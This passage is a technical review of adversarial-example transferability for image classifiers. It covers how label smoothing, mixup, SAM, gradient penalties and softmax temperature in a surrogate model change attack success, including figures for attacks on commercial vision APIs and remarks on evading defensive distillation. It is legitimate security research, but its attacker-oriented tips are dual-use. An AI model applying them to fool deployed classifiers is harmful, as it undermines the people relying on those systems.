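Developers often combine label smoothing with other augmentations, such as the mixup and cutmix in TorchVision's V2 recipe. Zhang and colleagues tested mixup and cutmix separately, along with cutout, which masks part of an image and leaves its label unchanged. The table gives transfer success against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at 8/255.

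| Surrogate training | Untargeted, mildest | Untargeted, strongest | Targeted, mildest | Targeted, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 47.5% | 50.7% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Mixup | 57.1% | 31.3% | 17.0% | 6.1% |
| Cutmix | 46.4% | 19.5% | 10.7% | 2.8% |
| Cutout | 78.7% | 63.9% | 35.8% | 17.4% |

The ordinary surrogate reached 79.9% and 39.4% in the same test. Label smoothing, mixup and cutmix were uniformly worse than the baseline. Mild cutout slightly beat it in a few tests, although Zhang and colleagues describe the augmented surrogates as uniformly worse in their slides.

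The strengths of these methods aren't directly comparable, because the mildest mixup and cutmix settings alter about one training image in ten, while even the mildest smoothing alters every label. The greater damage from smoothing at its mildest setting therefore doesn't show that it is more harmful than mixup. At their strongest settings, mixup and cutmix produced clearly worse surrogates on CIFAR-10.

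Each of the three label-changing parts of the V2 recipe lowered transfer when used alone, so the V2 weights would probably make a weaker surrogate than the V1 weights. This inference is indirect, because the effects may not add up when the parts are combined. Even a direct comparison of V1 and V2 couldn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

The evidence on vision transformers has the same limitation. These networks process an image as a sequence of patches, and earlier studies found them to be weaker surrogates than convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the usual training was partly responsible. They compared standard transformers with ones trained using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

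PGD examples crafted at 16/255 on the standard ViT-B/16 fooled a DenseNet-121 37.6% of the time. Those crafted on the SAM version fooled it 69.9% of the time, even though the SAM version was less accurate (80.2% versus 84.5%). For ViT-B/32, SAM raised the success rate from 35.7% to 55.8%. The SAM versions also had higher success rates against every other target model and when the attack used momentum and random resizing.

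The models in this comparison differed in more than their use of SAM. The standard models were pretrained on a larger dataset, then trained on ImageNet with mixup and RandAugment, a set of random image transformations. The SAM versions were trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. Zhang and colleagues don't list label smoothing in the standard recipe, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about its effect.

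SAM alone could also explain the improvement. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it raised a convolutional surrogate's untargeted success against the ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 97.5% at 8/255, with ordinary labels in both cases. The transformer results show that the training recipe matters a great deal, but they don't show that soft labels reduced the standard transformers' transfer success.

The label-smoothing results also apply only to labels that spread the remaining probability evenly. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022) reports higher transfer success with soft labels from a teacher model.

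### Commercial image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues also sent their ImageNette perturbations to three commercial services. The table shows the untargeted success rates as single values without error bars.

| Service | Ordinary, 8/255 | Smoothed, 8/255 | Ordinary, 16/255 | Smoothed, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Rekognition | 9.4% | 9.6% | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 30.0% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 43.0% |
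| Alibaba Cloud | 18.6% | 12.2% | 52.2% | 33.6% |

At a budget of 16/255, the smoothed surrogate achieved 64% of the ordinary surrogate's success on Alibaba Cloud, 80% on Baidu and 90% on AWS. In the laboratory tests at the same budget, even the mildly smoothed surrogate achieved only 41% to 50%. Smoothing still seems to reduce success on Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, but by less than in the laboratory, and any effect on AWS is too small to detect.

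The targeted results are harder to interpret. Success on Alibaba Cloud fell from 6.4% to 2.0% at 16/255, while on Baidu at 8/255 it rose from 11.6% to 12.6%. On AWS, the ordinary surrogate had a higher success rate with targeted attacks than with untargeted ones, which would be impossible if every targeted success also counted as an untargeted one. The two rates must use different criteria, so they can't be used to determine which kind of attack lost more success.

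Mao and colleagues concluded earlier that data augmentation doesn't correlate strongly with transfer to real services. Zhang and colleagues say their results contradict this, citing mainly mixup and cutmix. The disagreement is weaker for label smoothing alone, since one of the three services showed almost no difference.

### Tests by other groups and with other attacks

All of these figures come from one research group, and independent tests that change only the surrogate's label smoothing are hard to find. Recent studies of surrogate training often look at adversarial training instead. *The Scissors Effect* (2026), for example, compares standard surrogates with adversarially trained ones under attacks that resize the image during the search. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, more resizing helped transfer from standard surrogates but hurt transfer from adversarially trained ones. The pattern didn't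 hold on CIFAR-100, where the effect was close to zero.

The result is a reason not to judge a surrogate by a single attack, although it doesn't apply directly to label smoothing. The CIFAR-10 results with PGD and AutoAttack are another reason. Zhang and colleagues tested momentum and random resizing on an ordinary surrogate and on two trained with SAM, but not on smoothed ones. Momentum raised the ordinary surrogate's targeted success against DenseNet-121 from 70.8% to 76.1% at 8/255. A similar gain would recover only a small part of the success lost to smoothing, although a smoothed surrogate might respond differently.

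They didn't train surrogates with logit squeezing either. If the size of the logit gap determines how well attacks transfer from a surrogate, a squeezed surrogate should do about as badly as a smoothed one with a similar gap. But in Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST experiments, squeezing and smoothing affected the angles between the logits' gradients differently, so attacks from surrogates with similar gaps may not transfer equally well.

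## Why perturbations from smoothed surrogates transfer less

Attacks from smoothed surrogates might transfer badly because the surrogate's gradients are too small, because the attack often fails to fool even the surrogate, or because the perturbations point in directions that don't affect other models. Published measurements nearly rule out small gradients as the cause, and they show that failed attacks can explain only a limited part of the effect at mild smoothing. Direction is the most likely explanation, but the usual measure of direction accounts for only part of the evidence.

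### Surrogates with smaller gradients often transfer better

If small gradients were the cause, other training methods that shrink gradients should also produce poor surrogates. Zhang and colleagues tried two methods that penalize gradients directly. Input gradient regularization adds the length of the loss's input gradient to the training loss, and Jacobian regularization adds the size of the logit Jacobian. Zhang and colleagues also tried adversarial training with small perturbations, which penalizes rises in the loss close to each training image.

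The table gives PGD success rates against a ResNet-50 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 at 16/255 on ImageNette.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNette, untargeted | ImageNette, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 39.4% | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Slight adversarial training | 87.8% | 60.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| Input gradient regularization | 96.0% | 70.8% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
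| Jacobian regularization | 94.1% | 75.2% | 99.5% | 98.1% |

These methods usually improved transfer, whereas label smoothing always reduced it. One exception was the untargeted attack against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 at only 4/255, which succeeded 70.7% of the time from the ordinary surrogate but 63.7% with input gradient regularization.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the gradient lengths of the finished networks, so this argument assumes that the penalties worked as intended. They suggest that label smoothing also shrinks the gradient during training and attribute the lower curvature of smoothed models to this. If they are right, smoothing and input gradient regularization both make gradients smaller but have opposite effects on transfer.

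On ImageNet, *Defense That Attacks* compares four adversarially trained surrogates with four standard ones of the same architectures, each against eight standard and eight adversarially trained targets. The surrogates' adversarial training used perturbations of at most 2/255, so it was also fairly mild. Attacks from these surrogates reduced the average accuracy of standard targets to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for attacks from standard surrogates. The difference was much larger on adversarially trained targets, where average accuracy fell to 13.16% and 48.09% respectively.

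The attack in that experiment normalizes each gradient and takes the sign of a running total, so the gradient's size has no effect. The experiment therefore supports the broader point that a robust model can be a good surrogate, but it doesn't test whether gradient size affects transfer. The standard models also came from TensorFlow's public collection and had their own training recipes, which could account for some of the six-point difference on standard targets.

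### Attacks that fail on the surrogate

In these tests, a transfer succeeds only if the attack fools both the surrogate and the target. The success rate is therefore the share of images on which the attack fools the surrogate, multiplied by the share of those on which it also fools the target.

Suppose PGD fools the ordinary surrogate on nearly every image, and smoothing reduces transfer only by lowering that share. To explain the drop in untargeted success on CIFAR-10 from 79.9% to 47.5%, PGD would have to fool the mildly smoothed surrogate on only about 59% of images. That seems far too low, because Fu and colleagues saw substantial apparent robustness only at much stronger smoothing.

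The same calculation for targeted attacks gives 25% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNette, which are harder to rule out. Kannan and colleagues measured very low accuracy for a smoothed ImageNet model under a targeted white-box attack, but this doesn't resolve the question because accuracy doesn't measure how often the model predicted the attacker's chosen label.

The simplest test would be to report the attack's white-box success rate on each surrogate, then compare transfer only on images where the attack fooled the surrogate. If perturbations from smoothed surrogates still transferred less on those images, failure to fool the surrogate couldn't fully explain the gap.

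Restarts would help show whether PGD is getting stuck. If more starting points increased success on the surrogate but not on the target, the extra successful perturbations would be specific to the surrogate. Changing the attack loss would test the class weights. If a margin loss, or the logit loss in a targeted attack, restored transfer, the weights rather than the Jacobian would be the cause of the poor transfer.

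Only parts of this have been done. Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts transfer success from smoothness and gradient similarity across all their surrogates. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 target at 8/255, these two factors explained 88.5% of the variance, and adding accuracy and white-box success raised this only to 89.2%. The gain was at most five percentage points for any target model and budget. Attack failure is therefore unlikely to be a general explanation for poor transfer, but the regression pools many kinds of surrogate, as do the correlations with white-box success.

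AutoAttack is the closest thing to a direct test. It closed most of the untargeted gap on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNette. However, it changes the loss, the step size and the search at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

### Similarity between the two models' gradients

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients at the same image. It has a simple meaning for a very short step. If the attacker moves a fixed distance along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by that distance times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine. (PGD follows the gradient's signs, so this holds only approximately for it.)

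Zhang and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the input gradients of ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10. It was 0.141 when both networks were trained normally and 0.047 when only the surrogate used label smoothing. A short step along the smoothed surrogate's gradient would therefore raise a normally trained target's loss by about a third as much as an equal step along a normally trained surrogate's gradient.

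When both networks used label smoothing, the average cosine between their gradients was only 0.022. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size typically has a magnitude of about 0.018. Because these cosines can be positive or negative, their average over many images should be much closer to zero if the gradients were unrelated, so the two networks' gradients are related, but only weakly.

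Label smoothing, mixup and cutmix all greatly reduced similarity on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Cutout, which doesn't change the labels, reduced it much less. The next table compares the success rates of label smoothing and several other methods against an ordinary VGG-16 at 8/255. The ranges cover the mildest and strongest settings.

| Surrogate training | Similarity to ordinary VGG-16 | Untargeted | Targeted |
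|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% | 32.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8–46.8% | 9.0–12.8% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 27.6–49.1% | 5.0–13.8% |
| Cutmix | 0.036 | 15.7–37.6% | 2.3–8.3% |
| Input gradient regularization | 0.139 | 93.2% | 62.8% |
| Jacobian regularization | 0.185 | 91.3% | 69.6% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularization | 0.219 | 96.6% | 77.6% |

The surrogates with the lowest similarity transferred worst, and the one with the highest transferred best. Across all surrogates, the correlation between similarity and transfer success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the target and budget.

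But input gradient regularization left similarity almost unchanged and still raised untargeted success by more than 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gains to smoothness. A gradient that changes slowly remains useful further from the original image, so an attack can transfer well even when the initial alignment is modest. The correlation between smoothness and transfer was lower, at 0.41 to 0.77, but on CIFAR-10 it grew with the perturbation budget while the correlation for similarity shrank. This would be expected if the gradient at the clean image matters less as the attack moves away from it.

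No single method was best everywhere. SAM beat input gradient regularization in 11 of 12 untargeted tests on CIFAR-10 but lost 11 of 12 on ImageNette. The authors therefore combined SAM with a penalty on input gradients or the Jacobian.

### What the theory guarantees

The idea that both factors matter comes from *TRS*, in which Yang, Li and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the probability that an attack transfers. Zhang and colleagues adapted the lower bound, replacing a global measure of smoothness with local curvature.

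The lower bound rises with similarity because it subtracts a term containing √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients. The square root is the distance between the gradients after scaling both to length 1. For ordinary trained models, the bound can guarantee some transfer only if this distance is below 1, which means a cosine above 0.5. Even two ordinary networks averaged a cosine of 0.141 in the measurements above. The theorem is a reason to measure similarity and smoothness, but it can't predict how often these attacks transfer.

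The upper bound helps explain why a smooth surrogate can still be a bad one. Yang and colleagues show that few adversarial examples can fool two smooth models if the models' gradients are nearly perpendicular and the perturbation is small enough. Without smoothness, perpendicular gradients don't limit transfer in this way, because the models' decision boundaries can still run close together.

Lower curvature therefore helps an attacker only if the steadier gradient it produces also works on the target. Otherwise, the attack continues in an unhelpful direction. This may happen on a smoothed surrogate, though the upper bound requires both models to be smooth, and the ordinary targets in these experiments had no special training for smoothness.

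### Copying the target's training recipe

An attacker who suspects the target uses label smoothing might train the surrogate the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10. They don't state the perturbation budget, but the ordinary surrogate's results are close to its results against an ordinary VGG-16 at 8/255.

In the table, "matched" means that the surrogate had the same kind of training as the target.

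| Target's training | Similarity, ordinary surrogate | Similarity, matched | Untargeted, ordinary | Untargeted, matched | Targeted, ordinary | Targeted, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.3% | 46.7% | 34.6% | 11.9% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.3% | 54.4% | 37.5% | 15.8% |
| Cutmix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.5% | 54.6% | 42.4% | 14.2% |
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 | 76.3% | 79.1% | 38.8% | 32.9% |
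| Slight adversarial training | 0.131 | 0.178 | 51.3% | 77.0% | 20.2% | 43.0% |

Matching the surrogate to the target helped greatly against adversarially trained targets, but it made attacks on smoothed targets much weaker. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate worked about as well on the smoothed VGG-16 as on an ordinary one. So the smoothed network still shares many of the ordinary network's weaknesses, but its gradients don't seem to lead an attacker to them.

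The results in the table also fit poorly with gradient similarity as an explanation. For all three methods that soften labels, matching increased the similarity but reduced the success rate. With mixup, the cosine quadrupled while untargeted success fell by 15 percentage points. The ordinary surrogate fooled the smoothed target 72.3% of the time even though the cosine was only 0.014, a tenth of the value between two ordinary networks.

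In *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu and Zhu (2020) found that transfer between two ImageNet models can depend heavily on which one is the surrogate. Iterative attacks from a DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while those from the VGG-13 fooled the DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. The cosine similarity between two models' gradients is the same in both directions. Wu and Zhu concluded that similarity-based explanations are limited because they can't account for this asymmetry in transfer.

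The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients can be low because a smoothed target's gradient is a poor guide to the target's own weaknesses, as in the white-box masking experiments. Such a gradient hinders a transfer attack only when the smoothed model is the surrogate. This suggests that transfer depends on how well the surrogate's gradient points to weaknesses that models share, and that its agreement with the target's gradient is only a rough indication of this.

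### The part of a gradient that transfers

Wu and Zhu suspected that the loss surfaces of ordinary networks are rough at small scales, and that this roughness adds a component to the gradient that helps an attack only on that network. To remove it, they averaged the gradients from many copies of the image with random noise added. The averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the target's gradient than the original one did, and the similarity kept rising as they used more copies.

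They then split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into a part along the averaged gradient and a remainder perpendicular to it. In their plots, a small move in either direction changed the ResNet-34's prediction. A DenseNet-121 barely responded to the remainder but was still sensitive to the averaged direction. Two directions can therefore look equally good to an attacker who tests them on the surrogate, even though only one transfers.

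Perhaps label smoothing makes the model-specific component of the gradient larger. Wu and Zhu's results don't show whether it does, because they used networks with ordinary pretrained weights or standard training and didn't vary label smoothing. An easy test would be to average a smoothed surrogate's gradients over noisy images. If transfer recovered, small-scale roughness would be a likely cause, and if it didn't, the problem would lie in the network's broader response to the pixels.

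### Changes to the training distribution

Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They treat label smoothing as a change to the data distribution, because the network learns to associate each image with a slightly "wrong" label. They hypothesize that a large enough change will probably make the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of a target trained on the original distribution.

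The similarity measurements against ordinary targets fit this. They also fit the authors' suggestion that changing labels does more damage than changing images, since the three methods that alter labels reduced similarity the most. (Mixup and cutmix alter both, so only label smoothing isolates the effect of the labels.)

The matched test is much harder to explain by a mismatch in distributions. Two smoothed networks have learned from the same altered distribution, yet their cosine similarity is 0.022, compared with 0.141 between two ordinary networks. If the mismatch were the main problem, matching the distributions should have restored most of the similarity.

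A second, broader hypothesis in the same paper avoids this difficulty. It is that surrogates trained on the original data align better with target models *on average*, over many ways the target might have been trained. The smoothed surrogate also fits this hypothesis, since it was less similar than the ordinary surrogate to five of the six kinds of target and slightly more similar only to the smoothed one. But the hypothesis describes the results more than it explains them, because it gives no reason why training on the original data should produce more widely useful gradients.

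It is also odd to call uniform label smoothing a distribution shift, because the images don't change and each original label can be recovered from the smoothed one. If smoothing harms the gradient, it is presumably because the new loss pushes the network toward a finite logit gap and equal logits for all the wrong classes.

The "distribution shift" explanation doesn't identify which changes harm transfer, and it doesn't include a distance between distributions that would predict this in advance. Soft labels from a teacher model also change the label distribution, yet they reportedly improve transfer.

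### Lost similarities between classes

The demand for equal wrong-class logits suggests a more specific mechanism. Müller and colleagues studied the features that enter a network's last layer. The logit for class k is the product of these features h with a weight vector w_k, which they treat as a template for the class. The squared distance between the two is

‖h − w_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·w_k + ‖w_k‖².

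The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. If the templates have similar lengths, a larger logit means the image's features lie closer to that class's template.

With ordinary labels, an image of a cat that looks somewhat like a dog can lie closer to the dog template than to the truck template. Label smoothing penalizes this difference, because its loss is lowest when the image lies close to the cat template and equally far from all the others. This explains why smoothed models form tight clusters and lose information about how classes resemble each other.

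In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" network. Müller and colleagues found that teachers trained with label smoothing were often more accurate but produced worse students. A student learns partly from how similar the teacher's outputs show two classes to be, such as cat and dog, and a smoothed teacher's outputs contain little of this information.

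The same loss could hurt targeted attacks. To get a cat image classified as a fox, an attacker needs to know which pixel changes raise the "fox" logit. In an ordinary network, that logit probably responds to fox-like features such as pointed ears, which other networks have also learned to use. Smoothing trains the network to give every cat the same "fox" logit, however fox-like the cat is. Near the training images, this could weaken the response to shared features and leave a gradient that depends more on details specific to that network.

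An untargeted attack would depend less on this information, because it can succeed by suppressing evidence for "cat" until some other class scores higher. This would explain why smoothing harms targeted attacks more, but it is only an inference from two separate sets of experiments. Müller and colleagues didn't study transfer attacks, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much information about class similarities their surrogates encoded.

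Unlike label smoothing, mixup and cutmix don't spread the remaining probability evenly across the other classes, yet at their strongest settings they harmed targeted transfer on CIFAR-10 even more. Either they also erase class similarities, or a different mechanism is at work in at least some of these surrogates.

Targeted attacks towards both similar and dissimilar classes could test the idea. If attacks from an ordinary surrogate move "cat" to "dog" more easily than "cat" to "truck", smoothing should shrink that difference. A second test could compare the surrogate's and the target's gradients for the difference between two logits, such as "fox" minus "cat". The published cosines use the loss for the true class, so they don't show whether the direction towards a particular wrong class agrees between models.

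### Is a smoothed surrogate really smoother?

Zhang and colleagues found that curvature fell steadily as label smoothing got stronger. They consider this a benefit, but think the loss of similarity outweighs it. However, curvature depends on the scale of the logits, so a lower value may not mean that the gradient's direction has become steadier.

If a two-class model's logit gap changes at a constant rate as the pixels change, the gap's gradient points in the same direction everywhere. The table compares such a model, whose gap gradient has length 20, with a copy whose logits are all a quarter as large. It shows the gradient and curvature of cross-entropy for a confidently classified image and for one on the decision boundary.

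| Image | Model | Logit gap | Gradient length | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Original | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.018 |
| Confident | Logits divided by 4 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.75 |
| On the boundary | Original | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| On the boundary | Logits divided by 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

PGD takes the same steps on both models, but dividing the logits by four lowers the curvature sixteenfold at the boundary and raises it almost a hundredfold for the confidently classified image. The average curvature over many images could therefore rise or fall, depending on how many the model classifies with low confidence.

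ResNets normally use ReLU units, which make the logits exactly linear in the pixels within small regions of the input space. Inside such a region, the loss's second-derivative matrix is JᵀCJ, where J is the logit Jacobian and C depends only on the softmax probabilities. Its largest eigenvalue reflects the size of the Jacobian and the model's confidence, but doesn't measure the sudden changes in the gradient between regions that would misdirect an attack.

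Dividing the curvature by the gradient's length is an improvement, because it shows how quickly the gradient changes relative to its size. For cross-entropy this isn't quite enough. In the table, the ratio at the boundary still falls from 10 to 2.5, although the direction never changes in either model. A better measure would use the logit gap M itself and compare its gradient before and after a perturbation δ:

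‖∇M(x + δ) − ∇M(x)‖ / ‖∇M(x)‖.

This ratio is zero if the gradient stays the same and about 1.4 if it turns by a right angle without changing length. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change the ratio. A perturbation as large as the attack's budget would cross many of the linear regions.

Measuring this ratio on smoothed and ordinary surrogates would help to separate the remaining explanations. A low ratio on a surrogate that transfers badly would mean that its gradient is steady but points in an unhelpful direction. A high ratio would suggest that the gradient keeps changing as the attack moves. Averaging over noise or using a better search might then recover some of the lost transfer.

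## Temperature and calibration of the surrogate's outputs

Label smoothing changes both the surrogate's probabilities and its logit Jacobian. A temperature applied after training changes only the probabilities. Dividing the logits by T during training changes the weights the network learns, and setting T back to 1 afterwards does not undo this. An attacker can also put the temperature in the attack's loss instead of the surrogate, which produces the same gradient as dividing a trained model's logits by T.

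### Dividing a finished surrogate's logits

The calibration method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* divides a finished model's logits by a constant T. The input gradient of cross-entropy then becomes

(1/T) Jᵀ(p(T) − y),

where p(T) is the softmax of the divided logits. The Jacobian J stays the same because the weights do.

If the attacker maximizes a logit or a difference between logits, T only multiplies the gradient by 1/T. PGD discards that factor when it takes the sign, so it follows exactly the same path at any temperature. The same is true of cross-entropy with two classes. Its gradient is (1/T) · p₂(T) · (∇z₂ − ∇z₁), where class 1 is the true one, and T affects only the positive number in front. (This assumes that no value rounds to zero and that the attack doesn't accumulate raw gradients as momentum.)

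With more than two classes, cross-entropy weights each wrong class in proportion to e^{−M_i/T}, so a higher temperature makes the weights more equal. In the earlier example of the two-pixel cat image, the pull towards "dog" is (1, 0.2) with a logit gap M_i of 10, and the pull towards "fox" is (−1.5, 0.4) with a gap of 14.6.

| Temperature | Weight of dog | Weight of fox | Direction | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
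| 1 | 99% | 1% | (0.98, 0.20) | (+, +) |
| 5 | 72% | 28% | (0.29, 0.26) | (+, +) |
| 20 | 56% | 44% | (−0.11, 0.29) | (−, +) |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | (−0.25, 0.30) | (−, +) |

The gradient at the first pixel changes sign at a temperature just above 11. Above that temperature, the attacker darkens the pixel instead of brightening it, although the network hasn't changed.

At a very large T, an ordinary surrogate has the same equal weights as a smoothed surrogate at its optimum, but keeps its own Jacobian. This suggests a simple experiment, which is to run untargeted attacks from an ordinary surrogate at a large T. If the attacks still transferred well, equal weights couldn't be the reason that label smoothing harms transfer.

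The opposite experiment, sharpening a smoothed surrogate's outputs with T below 1, is less informative because if the gaps to all the wrong classes are equal, they remain equal at every temperature.

### Defensive distillation

Training at a high temperature T first became prominent as a defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed training a network at a high T, labelling the training images with its probabilities, and training a second network of the same architecture on those soft labels at the same T. The defender then deploys the second network at T = 1.

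At T = 100, distillation reportedly reduced the success rate of a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network.

The developers argued that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. They expected the weights to retain this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

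Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained with its logits divided by a temperature T can compensate by learning logits about T times as large. In their experiments, the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. When the defender stops dividing by T, these large logits saturate the softmax.

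To attack distilled networks, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature T again before computing the gradient and slightly changed how the attack chose pixels. Their attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, although they caution that they had adapted it to distilled ones.

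Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), describes two ways in which earlier attacks failed. Some used gradients that rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and dividing the logits by T or using a loss based on the logits fixed these attacks. Another attack used the logits, so its gradients didn't vanish, but it chose the wrong pixels because it treated all logits as equally important, including those far too low to affect the prediction.

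*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

### A new claim of robustness from high-temperature training

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained classifiers on ordinary labels, without a teacher network, at temperatures from 0.1 to 100. Moderately high temperatures often improved accuracy on clean images. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 74.58% at T = 1 to 78.27% at T = 30. A developer might therefore adopt the method without considering attacks.

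The temperature was used only in training, and all attacks were run at T = 1. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks.

| Training temperature | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The accuracies under PGD look far too high. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training kept only 42.63% accuracy under the same attack. At T = 100, the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples for more than half of all test images that PGD had left correctly classified. Even the accuracies under Carlini–Wagner may be too high, because this attack left the T = 1 model with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

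Xuan and colleagues say that attacking at T = 1 avoids weakening the gradients. The work on defensive distillation suggests that it weakens them if the model was trained at a high temperature, because the logits are very large when they are no longer divided by that temperature.

Rounding would explain the sudden jump between T = 10 and T = 30. In 32-bit arithmetic, the wrong classes' residuals round to zero at a logit gap of about 103. Training divides the logits by T, so a model trained at T = 10 reaches that gap when its divided logits differ by 10.3. At T = 30, they need to differ by only 3.4, which corresponds to a training loss of about 0.26 with ten classes. Many training images probably pass that point. Xuan and colleagues don't report the gaps, so this is an inference, but their plots show that PGD barely changed the logits of models trained at high temperatures.

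If the inference is right, the T = 10 model shows that the gradient's size matters little until it reaches zero. At a logit gap of 80, the residuals are around 10⁻³⁵, but PGD can still use their signs. The model's 0.56% accuracy under PGD is consistent with this.

The paper instead argues that high-temperature training leaves no wrong class closer than the others, so untargeted PGD gets a mixture of directions and a weak gradient. Equal weighting may well contribute. As the training temperature rose, the distances from an image's features to the wrong classes' weight vectors became more equal, up to a point, which resembles the effect of label smoothing.

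However, the paper also says these models are not robust to targeted attacks. A targeted attack that succeeds within the budget produces a wrong label, so it is also a successful untargeted attack. If such attacks work on most images, the high accuracy under untargeted PGD is gradient masking by definition. The paper gives no success rates for targeted attacks and no results for AutoAttack, rescaled logits or transferred perturbations.

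It also reports a smaller gain with adversarial training, where adding a temperature to the loss on clean images raised accuracy under PGD from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70. This gain is more plausible, but confirming it would require tests with stronger attacks.

An attacker using one of these networks as a surrogate could avoid the rounding problem by dividing the logits by the training temperature or using a margin loss. Neither fix would undo changes to the Jacobian, and the paper doesn't test transfer.

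### Fading gradients in targeted attacks

Temperature has been more useful inside the attack. In a targeted attack towards "fox", the cross-entropy weights of the competing classes shrink as "fox" pulls ahead, and the gradient shrinks with them. With 1,000 classes and a lead of 20 logits over every other class, these weights add up to only 0.000002. At T = 5 the same lead counts as 4, and the weights add up to 0.95. Dividing the logits by T also divides the gradient by 5, but it is still close to 100,000 times as large as at T = 1.

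In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, the logit loss −z_fox, whose gradient doesn't fade in this way. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), they also found that earlier studies had underestimated targeted attacks by stopping them after a few iterations.

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but divided the logits by a temperature T. They reasoned that if progress normally stalls when the target class's logit leads the runner-up's by 10, it should stall at a lead of about 50 with T = 5. Their second method, margin calibration, divides the logits by the difference between the two highest. Once the target class has the highest logit, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is always 1, so its probability can't exceed 73%.

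They also showed that the logit loss is the limit of cross-entropy at a very high temperature. All the probabilities approach 1/K, and the steps follow

∇z_fox − (the average gradient of all logits).

The average is close to zero because the classes' weight vectors in the last layer nearly cancel. This leaves the gradient of the "fox" logit, scaled by a factor that doesn't affect the sign step.

The next table shows targeted success on 1,000 ImageNet-style images after 300 iterations at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacks used momentum and random changes to the input.

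| Attack loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 29.1% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 53.9% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 66.4% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 63.6% | 13.8% |
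| Logit loss | 71.8% | 62.4% | 13.9% |
| Margin calibration | 76.5% | 65.7% | 14.5% |

All of the gain comes from changing the loss, since the surrogate is the same within each column. At T = 100, transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 72.3%, almost the same as with the logit loss, as the theory predicts.

The logit loss gains most of its advantage over ordinary cross-entropy late in the attack. After 20 iterations, cross-entropy had reached 27.0% on DenseNet-121 and the logit loss 31.4%. Over the next 280 iterations, cross-entropy gained about 16 percentage points and the logit loss about 40.

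A fading gradient can explain why ordinary cross-entropy does badly, particularly if the attack accumulates raw gradients. But the logit loss's gradient doesn't fade, so there must be another reason why T = 5 beats the logit loss by six points on DenseNet-121. It is likely the gradient's direction, because at T = 5 the attack still pushes harder against the strongest competing classes, while the logit loss doesn't distinguish between them. On the VGG-16 surrogate, however, the logit loss did clearly better than T = 5, so the best weighting of competing classes depends on the network.

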